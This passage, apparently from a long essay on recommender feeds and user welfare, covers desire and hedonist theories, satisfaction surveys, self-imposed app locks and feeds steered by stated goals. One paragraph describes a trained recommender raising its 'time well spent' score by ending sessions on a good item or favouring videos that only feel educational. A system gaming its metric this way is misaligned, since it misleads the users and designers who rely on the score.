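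He treats talk of a "true self" in the same way. He can make sense of an inauthentic desire only as one that conflicts with many of the person's other desires. The urge to keep scrolling often fits this description, since it can conflict with wanting to sleep, see friends and finish work. This may explain much of premise 2's appeal. People tend to endorse the desires that fit with the rest of what they want, and those desires would often come out ahead on a plain count anyway.

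Heathwood's requirement that a desire must last also explains why some clickbait doesn't benefit people. He considers a man who sees a late-night advertisement for a haircutting gadget and wants nothing more than to own one. If the desire has gone when the parcel arrives, he gains nothing from getting it. If he is pleased with the gadget and could afford it, Heathwood thinks he is better off, whatever one thinks of the advertising. A thumbnail can similarly create a desire that vanishes a few seconds into the video. Other desires last the whole session, even though the user never finds the videos appealing. Some desire theorists address these cases by distinguishing being disposed to seek something from being genuinely attracted to it, and count only genuine attraction. A compulsive hour of scrolling might then do the user no good, even if they have no second-order preferences.

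It is harder to say whether changing someone's tastes benefits her. Heathwood imagines twins in a dentist's waiting room, one enjoying the Muzak and the other enjoying Mozart through headphones. If their desires are equally strong, Heathwood thinks they are equally well off for that hour. The Mozart lover may have better taste, but taste belongs on a different scale from welfare, as do virtue, dignity and achievement. So a user who wishes she preferred lectures to gossip may care more about being admirable than about being better off. A filter that changed her tastes this way might make her more admirable without improving her welfare.

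Sometimes a new taste does raise welfare. Heathwood suggests that the Muzak lover may get bored sooner, and that cultivated desires may be more intense, which would make satisfying them worth more. He adds that someone who will never be able to afford the symphony is probably better off keeping his cheap tastes. Lectures are often free online, so money is seldom the obstacle for feed users. But a user who learned to love advanced mathematics she couldn't follow would gain a desire that mostly went unsatisfied.

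Heathwood suspects that his simple theory is false, because it counts desires about remote events that the person never learns of. Still, he shows that a desire theorist can explain most of what is wrong with compulsive scrolling without premise 2. This leaves a fairly modest version of the premise, that frustrating an endorsed desire usually harms a person more than frustrating an unendorsed one, because it usually frustrates a second-order desire as well and because endorsed desires tend to fit with her others. None of these arguments shows that a faint wish to be more cultured should take priority over a strong love of gossip.

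### Where pleasure and endorsement part

A hedonist designing a filter would have it select content for the pleasure it gives users. Designers can't observe pleasure directly, so they need a proxy such as a mood score. Proxies can be inaccurate, for instance when people rate a video politely or have forgotten most of it. But even with a perfect measure of pleasure, the filter's choices would sometimes differ from what the user endorses.

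Ashton and Franklin (2022) sort these cases by whether a person likes something and whether she likes that she does. A guilty pleasure is something she likes but wishes she didn't. They call the reverse, something she dislikes but wishes she liked, a "guilty hatred". A hard statistics course can be a guilty hatred for a student who finds the exercises tedious but wishes she enjoyed them. A filter that followed her enjoyment ratings would soon stop showing her the course. It would favor a soothing feed of pet videos and restored furniture, which she enjoys every night even though she despises it.

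She may also endorse an unpleasant experience without wishing it were pleasant. A documentary about a massacre might distress her for days. She would give it one star for enjoyment but be glad she saw it, and she might think less of herself if she had enjoyed it.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is an extreme case of the disagreement. The machine could give someone any experiences she liked, and she would believe they were real. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them. A feed could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. For example, polished videos might leave a user feeling that she understands statistics when she couldn't solve a single problem. She would rate the videos highly, but her wish to learn would still be unmet.

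Hedonists have good replies to much of this. Regret is itself unpleasant, so the soothing feed is worse than it looks to a designer who measures a user's mood only while she watches. Many of the other conflicts disappear over a longer period. The course is tedious in March, but by autumn the student may enjoy being good at something. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which a little randomness in recommendations tends to improve long-term satisfaction by helping people discover new tastes. The result is theoretical, but it illustrates how a feed that predicts tonight's enjoyment very accurately could still produce less enjoyment over a year. People may refuse the machine because they fear it will break down or because they are attached to the lives they already have.

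The gap between hedonism and desire theories narrows further if pleasure depends on desire, because both would then often count the same things as good for a person. Heathwood (2005) argues in *Desire-satisfaction theories of welfare* that pleasure is reducible to desire, meaning roughly that an experience is pleasant because the person wants it while she is having it.

The documentary is still a problem for hedonism, since watching it may never bring enough happiness to outweigh the distress. Regret is also a problem, because a filter could remove it in two ways. If guilt spoils a user's evenings on the soothing feed, the filter could show her less of the feed, or it could relieve the guilt, perhaps with posts about how everybody needs to switch off. If both would make her equally happy, a hedonist has to call them equally good for her. Those posts might help users who feel needlessly guilty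 about resting. But a user who has thought about it and wants to live differently would have reason to object to them, even if they worked. This is probably the best reason to think that endorsement matters to wellbeing apart from its effects on how people feel.

### Asking whether time was well spent

Instead of using the mood scores, a designer could ask users afterwards, "Was your time well spent?" Griffith's *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations* describes a more elaborate proposal from the research organisation Forethought for recommenders to optimise for "long-term user endorsement". The proposal relies on retrospective measurement, user interviews and models that draw on several sources of evidence about preferences.

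This question is better than an enjoyment rating because a user can say yes to the documentary and no to the pet videos. It is still a proxy, since her answer may reflect her mood when the survey appears or what she thinks a sensible adult should say. She may also think an hour of political argument was well spent but still wish she enjoyed arguing less, in which case her yes doesn't reflect that second-order preference.

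These errors matter more once engineers train a system to raise the score, because it could do so without showing better items. It could learn to end sessions on a worthwhile item that improves a user's memory of the rest, or to favour videos that feel educational over videos that teach. The score could also rise because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 100 users answer the survey, and 60 say yes. If 20 of the dissatisfied users then delete the app, 60 of the remaining 80 say yes, so the score rises from 60% to 75% even though the feed hasn't improved for anyone.

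Designers can limit the damage by keeping some measures out of the training. They could survey a sample of users again a month later, include people who have left, and test whether those who wanted to learn statistics can now use it. They would need to look at these results before concluding that a rising score means users are better off.

Targets based on behaviour avoid surveys but have a related weakness. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) tested a recommender in which one module maximises engagement and another discourages excessive sessions. The test used simulated users who differed in impulsivity and preferences, with 200 runs for each type of user. The recommender reduced addiction-like behaviour without lowering engagement, compared with one that only maximised engagement. If real users responded the same way, many would probably be grateful.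 But willing and unwilling scrollers can have identical sessions, and a module that relies only on session data would restrain both.

### Khosrowi and Beck's challenge

Many researchers already justify recommenders by their benefits to users. They usually argue that the system estimates what people prefer and shows them more of it, and that satisfying people's preferences is good for them. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that this justification is defective because research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. As a result, they argue, most of this research has no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare, and relies instead on economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They question whether recommenders have genuine information about welfare-relevant preferences,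 and outline an interdisciplinary research programme to supply the missing theory.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) identifies a similar gap in systems that suggest places to go. Two people may visit the same places but weigh the journey against the enjoyment differently, so the same suggestion may not benefit both. The paper proposes that a recommender should estimate the user's net utility before suggesting anything. If the benefit is doubtful, it should make a more cautious suggestion or make none and let the user choose. A feed could likewise stop when it has nothing likely to be worth the user's time, but its designers would still have to decide what goes into net utility.

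*Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) argues that machine learning should borrow from welfare economics, which studies how to allocate limited resources among self-interested people to maximise social benefit. This could help a platform weigh one user's interests against another's, but the platform couldn't use it to determine whether gossip benefits a user who clicks on it and wishes she hadn't.

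Second-order preferences would fill part of the gap that Khosrowi and Beck identify. A designer could say that when a user's desires conflict, the ones she endorses are the ones that matter to her welfare. This would give him an explicit theory that explains why a click can be a poor guide to her good. He would still need to defend premise 2 and get better evidence of what she endorses than most platforms collect.

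Second-order preferences also leave most of the ranking undecided. Often a user has no view about which of her desires should move her, and when she does, it is usually general. If she wants to prefer lectures to gossip, the system might move forty lectures above the gossip, but it still couldn't determine which lecture to put first or what to do with the photographs of her niece. For that it must use her first-order preferences, mostly as inferred from her clicks and viewing times. Khosrowi and Beck's doubts about that inference would then apply to most of what she sees.

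## Commitment devices that limit one's own later use

A user can sometimes act on her own second-order preferences, so the platform doesn't have to infer them. On Sunday afternoon, for example, she can set the app to block something she expects to want on Monday night. Economists and philosophers call this a commitment device.

### What counts as a commitment device

The economist Thomas Schelling began by studying how people gain an advantage over others by giving up options, as a negotiator does when he makes himself unable to concede. He later noticed that people use the same tactic on themselves. In "Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice" (1984), he describes a clinic in Denver where cocaine addicts could leave a signed letter confessing their addiction, which the clinic would mail if a random test found the drug.

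The philosopher Jon Elster took the title of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) from Homer's hero, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster defines binding oneself as carrying out one decision now to make it more likely that one will carry out another later. The first decision has to set off some process in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count. It also has to be easier to make than the second would have been without it.

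A user who resolves to stop at ten o'clock has a goal but no commitment device. A phone alert at ten is a reminder, and it leaves the feed as easy to use as before. If the company switches autoplay off by default, that is a nudge, because it makes her more likely to stop but she can undo it with a tap. Switching autoplay off becomes a commitment device when she does it herself and arranges that she can't switch it back on until the next day.

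A hard limit makes the later choice impossible, or requires money, effort or waiting to make it. A soft limit relies on the discomfort of breaking one's own rule. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *SwitchTube*, contrast Apple's Screen Time, which lets people tap past a limit, with Freedom, a desktop program that blocks websites and has no override. A soft limit is a borderline case under Elster's definition because it changes so little outside the user's head.

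### Why people plan to stop and then don't

The standard explanation is present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Laibson (2018) writes it as:

U<sub>t</sub> = u<sub>t</sub> + β(δu<sub>t+1</sub> + δ²u<sub>t+2</sub> + …)

Here u is how well each period goes, δ is the ordinary discount factor for distant events, and β is a further discount factor for everything later than now. Suppose δ = 1 and β = 0.6. An evening of scrolling gives a user 5 units of enjoyment but makes the next day 7 units worse, because she is tired and has unfinished work.

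Judged a day ahead: 0.6 × (5 − 7) = −1.2

Judged in the moment: 5 − 0.6 × 7 = +0.8

A day ahead, a user discounts the enjoyment of scrolling and its later harm equally because both are in the future, so she plans not to scroll. When the evening comes, the enjoyment is immediate and she discounts only the harm, so she scrolls even though she has learned nothing new.

If she foresees this, she has a reason to restrict her later use in advance. Many people foresee it only partly. If she thinks her β is 0.8, she expects to value the scrolling at 5 − 0.8 × 7 = −0.6 when the time comes, so she will trust herself to stop and see no point in a lock.

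The same arithmetic explains how a lock can work even if she can open it. Suppose the app lifts the lock at her request, but only after a wait long enough that scrolling no longer counts as "now". She then discounts the enjoyment as well as the downside, gets −1.2 again, and leaves the lock in place. On the evening when her sister posts wedding photographs, the enjoyment is worth 9. Lifting the lock is then worth 0.6 × (9 − 7) = +1.2 even after the wait, so she lifts it and sees the photographs, which a lock with no release would have prevented.

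Present bias sets two first-order preferences against each other, but a user who locks her own app also gives some evidence of a second-order volition. One lock is weak evidence, though. Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want* points out that addicts also flush the bottle in moments of resolve, so the test is whether the resolve governs behaviour over time.

### What happened when people could lock their own apps

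Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran the most thorough test, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022 as *Digital Addiction*. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phone use, and analysed the 1,933 who finished. Everyone installed an Android app that recorded screen time. Participants were spending 153 minutes a day on the apps the study followed: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

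A random 60% of participants could set a daily time limit for each app on their phone, and any change took effect the next day. The app closed when they reached the limit. A fifth of this group could extend their time immediately. The others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, or couldn't extend it at all. The surveys encouraged participants to set limits that matched their ideal use, but participants weren't paid to do so.

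About 89% of the group set a binding limit at some point, meaning one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day (16%) less than people without limits. In the final week, the gap was still 19 minutes a day. Their limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day if they had always held, but people often extended them.

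Participants used other phone apps for 12 more minutes a day, and their estimates suggest they also spent about four more minutes on other devices. Total screen time may therefore have fallen by only six to ten minutes. Whether this counts as failure depends on what people switched to. Someone who replaced Facebook quarrels with a podcast may have got what she wanted, and the time went to apps that people had been less inclined to limit.

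In a separate random draw, a quarter of participants were offered $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, with no detectable shift to other apps. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as a sign of habit formation, in which using less now reduces demand later. This is encouraging for users who want their urge to weaken, although the researchers measured only how long people used the apps.

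Both groups said their screen time had moved closer to their ideal, and they reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep to the phone. An index of subjective wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations with the bonus and by 0.04 with the limits, though the second increase was too small to distinguish from no effect. Neither treatment clearly changed happiness, anxiety or depression. So the limits helped people use their phones more as they had planned, but did not make them measurably happier. A desire theorist would count that as a benefit, while a hedonist would want more evidence that people felt better.

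Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) caution in their policy brief *Digital addiction* that the experiment began with the pandemic and predates most of the growth in short video, and that people who had not been guided through setting limits would probably have used them less. The need for limits also varies widely. Using an economic model fitted to the results, they estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of daily use on average, but under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%.

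### Soft limits and short delays

Most phones and apps come with soft limits, and the evidence that these work is poor. Nesi's *Are screen time limits backfiring?* summarises ten experiments by Silverman, Srna and Etkin, with over 3,000 adults in all. In most of them, participants divided five or six minutes between something enjoyable, such as browsing Pinterest, and paid typing. People who first set a limit by choosing when a reminder would appear usually spent at least as long on the enjoyable activity as people without one. They seem to have treated the limit as a budget they were free to spend. Only very low limits reduced their time. In one experiment, 51% believed the limit was making them spend less time, and only 8% correctly said it was making them spend more.

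These tasks lasted minutes, so they are a weak guide to months of ordinary use, but field reports are consistent with their results. Ole Miss' *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025) describes research in which platforms' encouragement to cut down appeared to lead some users to spend hours longer online. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* covers studies in which limits made no difference to wellbeing, but too few participants kept to them to show what a real reduction would do.

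A short delay works better than a reminder. When someone opens a chosen app, the app One Sec makes them wait briefly and offers to cancel. According to *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), 280 people in a field experiment opened those apps 57% less over six weeks. That figure doesn't measure time spent in the apps, which could stay the same if people opened them less often but stayed longer. *Before You Scroll Again* also cites a systematic review in which strong lockouts worked better than notifications but often frustrated people.

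Designers therefore face a trade-off, because people regret a lock that is too strict and abandon the tool, while a lock that is too easy to lift does little. Lukoff and colleagues report that users of an earlier tool, HabitLab, tended to start with difficult interventions and drift towards easier ones. The best length for a delay is still unsettled. The 2020 experiment randomly assigned different delays, which Allcott and colleagues are now comparing in further work.

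### Commitments inside a filter

A timer can help people who want to scroll less, but it doesn't change what they see while scrolling. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users, who named 817 changes they wanted to make. Only 37% of these were about spending less time. Another 28% were about seeing more of some kind of video, most often educational, and 23% were about seeing less of some kind.

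A filter can hold a user to changes like these. If she wants to see fewer arguments, she could hide political ones for four weeks and set a one-day wait before she can bring them back. Stricter settings could take effect immediately, because she doesn't need protection from an urge to see fewer arguments. If she wants to scroll less, her feed could stop after forty posts until the morning. In the model where a user has an impulsive and a deliberate side, this stop gives her a chance to leave that a moreish item would have taken away. If she wants to learn more, the app could open on a search box and keep recommendations off until the next day.

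Lukoff and colleagues tested something like the last design in an Android app they built, which played YouTube videos in two modes. Focus mode opened on a search box, hid recommendations unless the user chose to see some, and had no autoplay or related videos. Explore mode had all three, with an endless page of popular videos. Forty-six people who wanted to change how they used YouTube spent a week with each mode and then a third week with a switch between the two. After their sessions, they rated from 1 to 7 how well the session had supported their personal goals. The median rating was 4.3 for Explore, 4.8 for Focus and 5.3 for the switch.

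People spent more time in Focus than in Explore, a median of 145 minutes a week against 117, but they watched fewer videos, each for longer, and several said the time felt better spent. A designer who looked only at minutes would have concluded that the filter had failed.

The comparison favors Focus because the researchers deliberately made Explore distracting. They added the word "viral" to every search, so a search for a turkey recipe might return a dog cooking Thanksgiving dinner. Unlike YouTube's, the recommendations weren't personalized, which probably made them both less useful and less tempting. People always used the switch last, when they knew the app best, and its advantage over Focus on goals was not statistically significant.

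Lukoff and colleagues acknowledge that the version with the switch also isn't really a commitment device, since people can leave Focus mode without penalty. They suggest it worked because people began with a search and never saw the recommendations that would have distracted them. One participant searched for cake decorating, watched a video, and only then turned on related videos. This may be enough for someone who gets distracted on the way to a lecture, but someone who goes looking for quarrels would need the lock.

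Unlike timers, locked filters depend on a classifier. If it mistakes an election report for a quarrel, the lock hides something the user never chose to block. She should be able to see at least the plain titles of what the filter has hidden, and release one wrongly hidden item without unlocking the whole topic. The lock also works only within the app, so a user who wants fewer arguments gains little if she finds the same ones on another platform.

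A waiting period also suits a user who values turning down quarrels herself, which she couldn't do if the filter silently removed them. She can ask to see the quarrels, think it over during the day, and withdraw the request.

### Does taking up a commitment show that someone wants it?

Economists have often treated demand for commitment as proof that people know they lack self-control. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, give good reasons to doubt this. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between an unconditional $80 and $80 only if they made at least a set number of visits in the next four weeks. The second option could never pay more than the first, so the only reason to choose it was the incentive to go to the gym. When the threshold was 8 visits, 64% chose it, compared with 49% at 12 visits and 32% at 16.

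Carrera and colleagues then offered people $80 on condition that they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the threshold. Few gym members can need help exercising less, and people who accepted one kind of contract were more likely to accept the other. According to the abstract of a later version, about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Some people had probably misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, or felt they ought to say yes to the experimenter.

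Taking a contract was also unrelated to separate measures of how much people thought they lacked self-control. Those who learned how much members overestimate their visits became less likely to sign up. Using a model fitted to the data, the researchers estimate that the contracts left people who took them $8 to $19 worse off on average. Many missed the threshold and lost the money, while others put off their visits and then crammed them into the last days. In the model, people's actual β was 0.55 but they believed it was 0.84, so they badly underestimated how much they would procrastinate.

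Savings accounts have produced similar losses. *When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment in which low-income clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Bank savings rose considerably on average, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties were too small to keep them to the plan.

Allcott and colleagues reply that the criticism applies less to their experiment. The gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, whereas the phone users lived with their limits for 12 weeks and could change them on any day. People who used the limits more also scored higher on the addiction questions and said they wanted to cut down, a pattern that random error wouldn't produce. Participants' valuations of the bonus, a measure that Carrera and colleagues prefer, implied even larger self-control problems.

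This is convincing evidence that the demand was not mostly noise. It does less to rule out social pressure, since the surveys suggested limits to people who had just said how much they would ideally use their phones. Inertia may also have raised the 78%, because a limit stays in place until someone removes it. But a binding limit interrupts the user repeatedly, so an arbitrary one would soon have become a nuisance, and only about 4% opted out permanently.

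A filter can reduce the remaining risk by showing a user how often she opened quarrels last month, then letting her try the filter unlocked for a week before she commits. It can also impose a wait instead of a fee, so that a mistaken commitment leads to a dull evening rather than the loss of $80. A platform could adapt the gym test by offering a sample of users a locked filter that shows them more quarrels. If many of the same people accepted both this filter and the one that shows fewer, the platform would have reason not to treat either choice as strong evidence of what they want.

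### Does the earlier self have the right to decide?

Calling β a bias assumes that a user is right when she plans on Sunday not to scroll on Monday, and wrong when she scrolls anyway. This assumption has some support, since on any day before Monday she would judge that the evening's scrolling isn't worth it, and she disagrees only on Monday night. But holding a judgment on more days doesn't make it correct, and on Monday she may know something she didn't know on Sunday. Schelling discusses a woman who asks her doctor beforehand to withhold anaesthetic during childbirth even if she begs for it. Once in labour, she knows how bad the pain is. A user who has had a terrible day may likewise know that she needs an hour of mindless scrolling.

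Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a harder case. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document. She may feel that she still owes loyalty to the young man she made the promise to, and that her husband can't release her from it.

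In Derek Parfit's example of the nineteenth-century Russian, a young nobleman signs a document that will give away his land, and asks his wife to promise not to let him revoke it if his ideals change. A platform that enforces a lock is in the wife's position. Suppose a user blocks political argument for ten years when she is 20. At 27 she has joined a campaign and wants to follow the debate. She now believes the arguments are worth her time, so she isn't giving in to temptation. If the platform refuses to lift the lock, it puts her earlier views ahead of her current ones.

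Parfit thinks that psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, is what matters in a person's survival, and that it weakens over time. On this view, the user who plans on Sunday has a strong claim to speak for herself on Monday, when she still shares nearly all of the same aims, and a 20-year-old has less of a claim to speak for herself at 27. The nobleman also has a justification that the user lacks, because the peasants stand to gain from his promise. Her lock affects mostly herself, so she wrongs hardly anyone by lifting it.

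Brown suggests that authenticity may require commitment over time, since someone who decided every week who she wanted to be would hardly seem authentic. But a person can keep a commitment by renewing it, so it doesn't follow that people must be able to bind themselves for long periods to form a distinct identity. Someone who renews a filter every month for a year has shown more constancy than someone who locked it once and forgot about it.

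So a lock should expire after a few weeks, and the platform should then ask the user whether she wants to renew it, preferably at the time of day when she first set it. Until then, a waiting period before unlocking can help distinguish temptation from a change of mind, because temptation usually passes within a day and a change of mind usually doesn't. But a strong craving can outlast a day, and a user who changes her mind on Monday is still locked out that night. Users should therefore choose the length of the wait themselves, up to a maximum that the platform sets, and those who expect strong cravings could choose a longer one.

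Most platforms earn more when users watch more, so they have an interest in releasing users from their locks. A platform that isn't allowed to lift a lock early could still message the user every evening to ask whether she wants to start the waiting period for removing it. The terms of the lock should forbid such messages, so that only the user can bring up removing it.

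## Feeds that follow goals the user states

A lock can hold a user to an instruction, but the system still has to decide how that instruction applies to each post. Suppose she tells her feed "more learning, fewer arguments". This is a user-set goal, an aim for the feed that she states and can inspect and change. The system no longer has to guess from her clicks that she wants to learn, but it has to apply those four words to thousands of posts she has never seen.

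### From four words to a ranking rule

The designer first has to decide where posts will come from. If a user wants statistics lectures but her feed draws only on accounts she follows, and few of them teach anything, no ranking will show her many lectures. She could add a list of statisticians or a search for "regression", although the search would also find posts about sleep regression in toddlers.

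Arguments are hard to filter by topic because they can be about anything. Muting "politics" would hide a calm explanation of how pollsters weight their samples but let through an angry argument about football. Software that detects hostility would do better, but it could still mistake banter between friends for a fight.

Ranking posts, unlike removing them with a filter, requires trading one quality against another. The designer has to decide whether an excellent lecture from last week should come before a decent one from this morning, and whether the number of likes should matter. If popular posts rank higher, some quarrels will probably come back, because quarrels attract replies.

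A public disagreement between two statisticians about how to test a new drug is an edge case, because it is both a lesson and an argument. The user might want to see it if the statisticians are civil, or she might want to avoid it because she knows she would join in. Her four-word goal doesn't settle the question, and she may never have considered it.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty the articulation gap and connect it with two findings from psychology. People tend to think they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step. They also plan for the ideal case and overlook what could go wrong, as when someone who asks for "funny posts" pictures the ones she will like.

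### Describing a feed in ordinary language

Researchers have tried several ways to close this gap on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the user types a description of the feed she wants, and a language model drafts a plan that she can edit. The plan lists sources, things to include and things to limit. She marks each thing to include as "preferred" or "strongly preferred", and each thing to limit as "show less often" or "never show".

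Bonsai then collects up to 100 recent posts from each source and checks for new ones every half hour. The language model gives each post a score from 0 to 10. Strongly preferred posts get 8 to 10, posts that the instructions don't mention get 3 or 4, and posts the user wants to see less often get 1 or 2. Bonsai removes posts that score 0. For the statisticians' exchange, a single score must reflect both that she strongly prefers statistics and that she wants fewer arguments.

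Finally, Bonsai ranks the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, and combines the three rankings using weights the user picks from four presets. Each post earns points for its place in each ranking. If only two posts remain, a more relevant tutorial and a newer, more popular quarrel, the tutorial comes first only if relevance carries more than half the total weight. Bonsai measures popularity by counting likes, reposts and replies, so a user who picks the "Trending" preset lets other people's engagement influence her feed again.

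Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025, and El Malki and colleagues interviewed them before and after. The participants built 36 feeds, 15 of which included instructions to filter something out. One participant followed researchers who also posted about politics, and was pleased that the feed kept their research and dropped the rest. To check the system's accuracy, annotators compared posts from 14 of the feeds with the users' instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant and 16% irrelevant, and said another 7% should have been excluded.

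Some participants felt relieved that the feed ignored their behaviour. They could like a friend's post or reply to a stranger without worrying that they would see more of the same. Others found it uncomfortable to put their wishes into words, which a feed that follows clicks doesn't require. One wanted to see less of a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when the people living through the conflict couldn't ignore it.

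Four of the 15 participants put a lot of effort into maintaining their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five were content with their first feed after a few edits. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one. One participant wanted more control but also wanted "to continue to be lazy".

### Asking about what the user left out

A system can also ask about edge cases before it builds the feed. Popowski and colleagues designed an interview in which a language model asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, then what qualities the posts should have, such as tone or depth. After each answer, the user says whether the preference is mild, ordinary or essential. The system writes a detailed specification from the answers, discards clearly irrelevant posts, and ranks the rest. The researchers separated filtering from ranking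 because, when they combined the two, posts on an excluded topic could still score well by meeting the user's other requests.

The researchers tested the interview on 400 people in the United States. Everyone first wrote a description of a feed without help. They then randomly assigned people either to the interview or to writing a second description with written advice that covered similar points. Each person saw two feeds side by side, one from each attempt, and rated the top 20 posts in each. All the posts came from a fixed set of 20,000.

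Of those who had the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred the feed from their unaided description, and 23% had no preference. The interview always came second, and people might have improved on any second attempt, so the group given written advice serves as a comparison. The advice made little difference, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in the unaided ones, and disliked 22% compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, they would like roughly one more and dislike one fewer.

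Much of the benefit seems to have come from simple questions. When one person asked for news of "my community", the interviewer asked where that was and learned it was northeast Ohio. A sports fan whose first feed was mostly soccer was able to name the four leagues they cared about. The interview took longer than writing with advice, but people found it no more mentally demanding and slightly less frustrating.

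The interview could also make a feed too specific. Several people who preferred their unaided feed said that the interview-based one was repetitive. Someone who wanted *Star Wars* posts got more of them from the unaided description, apparently because the interview added requests that diluted the main one when few posts could satisfy them all. People who had been interviewed also rated the posts in their unaided feeds lower than the advice group did, possibly because thinking about what they wanted had made them harder to please.

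### Finding and undoing mistakes

No interview can anticipate every post, so users also need to correct the feed while they read. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) describes a system that lets users turn a reaction to a post into a rule, and see, change or delete their existing rules. A language model labels posts by topic and proposes rules, but a rule takes effect only if the user accepts it. A fixed formula ranks the posts, so the system can trace a post's position back to particular rules.

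The researchers first held an hour-long session with each of seven people, using filters for keywords and authors. Keywords often failed to capture what people meant. One participant wanted less political content, couldn't think of words that would identify it, and settled for lowering the priority of certain authors.

Ten people, two of whom had taken part in the first study, then compared three versions in sessions of about 75 minutes. The simplest had buttons on each post for seeing more or fewer posts like it. The second added filters, written requests and a visible list of stored preferences. The third could also match posts by meaning, explain why a post had appeared, and restore an earlier set of rules. It labeled each post with its topics, so a user could ask for more of one and less of another.

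The buttons recorded users' judgments but not their reasons. When one participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, the system inferred that they disliked art and design. Keyword rules hid useful posts that contained an excluded word. Someone's feed emptied when they excluded a dietary term, and matching by meaning instead brought the posts back. Pilot requires a closer match to exclude a post than to include one, since users can see a wrongly included post but not a wrongly hidden one.

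More controls did not always mean more work. Four of the ten participants found a simpler version more demanding than a richer one, mainly because problems were harder to identify and fix. But five said that the fullest version's controls interfered with reading, while one said this of the simplest version. The study can't show which of the two richer versions is better, because seven participants preferred whichever of them they had tried first.

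Rules also pile up. One participant expected their quick reactions to spoil the feed and thought they would have to fix the list of rules every couple of days. A user who presses "rarely show" after each annoying post might find a month later that she has filtered out half the posts about statistics.

Variety was harder to ask for than any topic. Six participants wanted more variety or balance, and one wanted about a tenth of the feed to ignore their instructions. Brown gives an example of what a feed that only follows instructions could miss. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music with lesbian themes, which she would probably never have requested. Brown suggests that a system could point out such a pattern and ask whether the user wants more of it.

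The three systems were tested on different groups and for different lengths of time:

| Study | Participants | Time | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Malki and colleagues | 15 | Median of 11 days | Interviews, use of the feeds, relevance of posts |
| Popowski and colleagues | 400 | One session of about 40 minutes | Preference between feeds, ratings of posts, effort |
| Goyal and colleagues | 7, then 10 | Single sessions of about 60 and 75 minutes | Interviews, use of controls, ratings of effort and trust |

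None of these studies measured wellbeing. One Bonsai user said that seeing only science news made them "very happy", but a remark in an interview is weak evidence about how someone's life is going. The studies give fairly good evidence that people can get closer to the feed they have in mind, but they don't show that someone who asked for more learning learned anything, or that someone who asked for fewer arguments came to enjoy arguments less.

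### Steering a feed without stating a goal

Most people steer their feeds by what they click and skip. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine when this can work. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has a deliberate side and an impulsive side. Her deliberate side decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive side determines how long she stays. The algorithm is designed to maximise engagement and infers what kind of user she is from the items she accepts and refuses.

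The model has two kinds of item, gossip and lectures. Gossip holds everyone's attention for longer, but some users get more value from lectures. If there are enough of these users, their willingness to refuse gossip can lead the algorithm to start with lectures. Otherwise it starts with gossip, and they have to give up something now to get better recommendations later.

Suppose gossip is worth 8 to her and a lecture 10. She multiplies the value of each later item by a further factor of γ, which is less than 1. If one refusal is enough to identify her, her choices are:

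Accept gossip every time: 8 + 8γ + 8γ² + … = 8/(1 − γ)

Refuse once, then get lectures: 0 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10γ/(1 − γ)

Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many items ahead she takes into account. Hers must be longer than 5. In general, for a gossip item worth r<sub>g</sub> and a lecture worth r<sub>l</sub>, she needs:

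Planning horizon > r<sub>l</sub>/(r<sub>l</sub> − r<sub>g</sub>)

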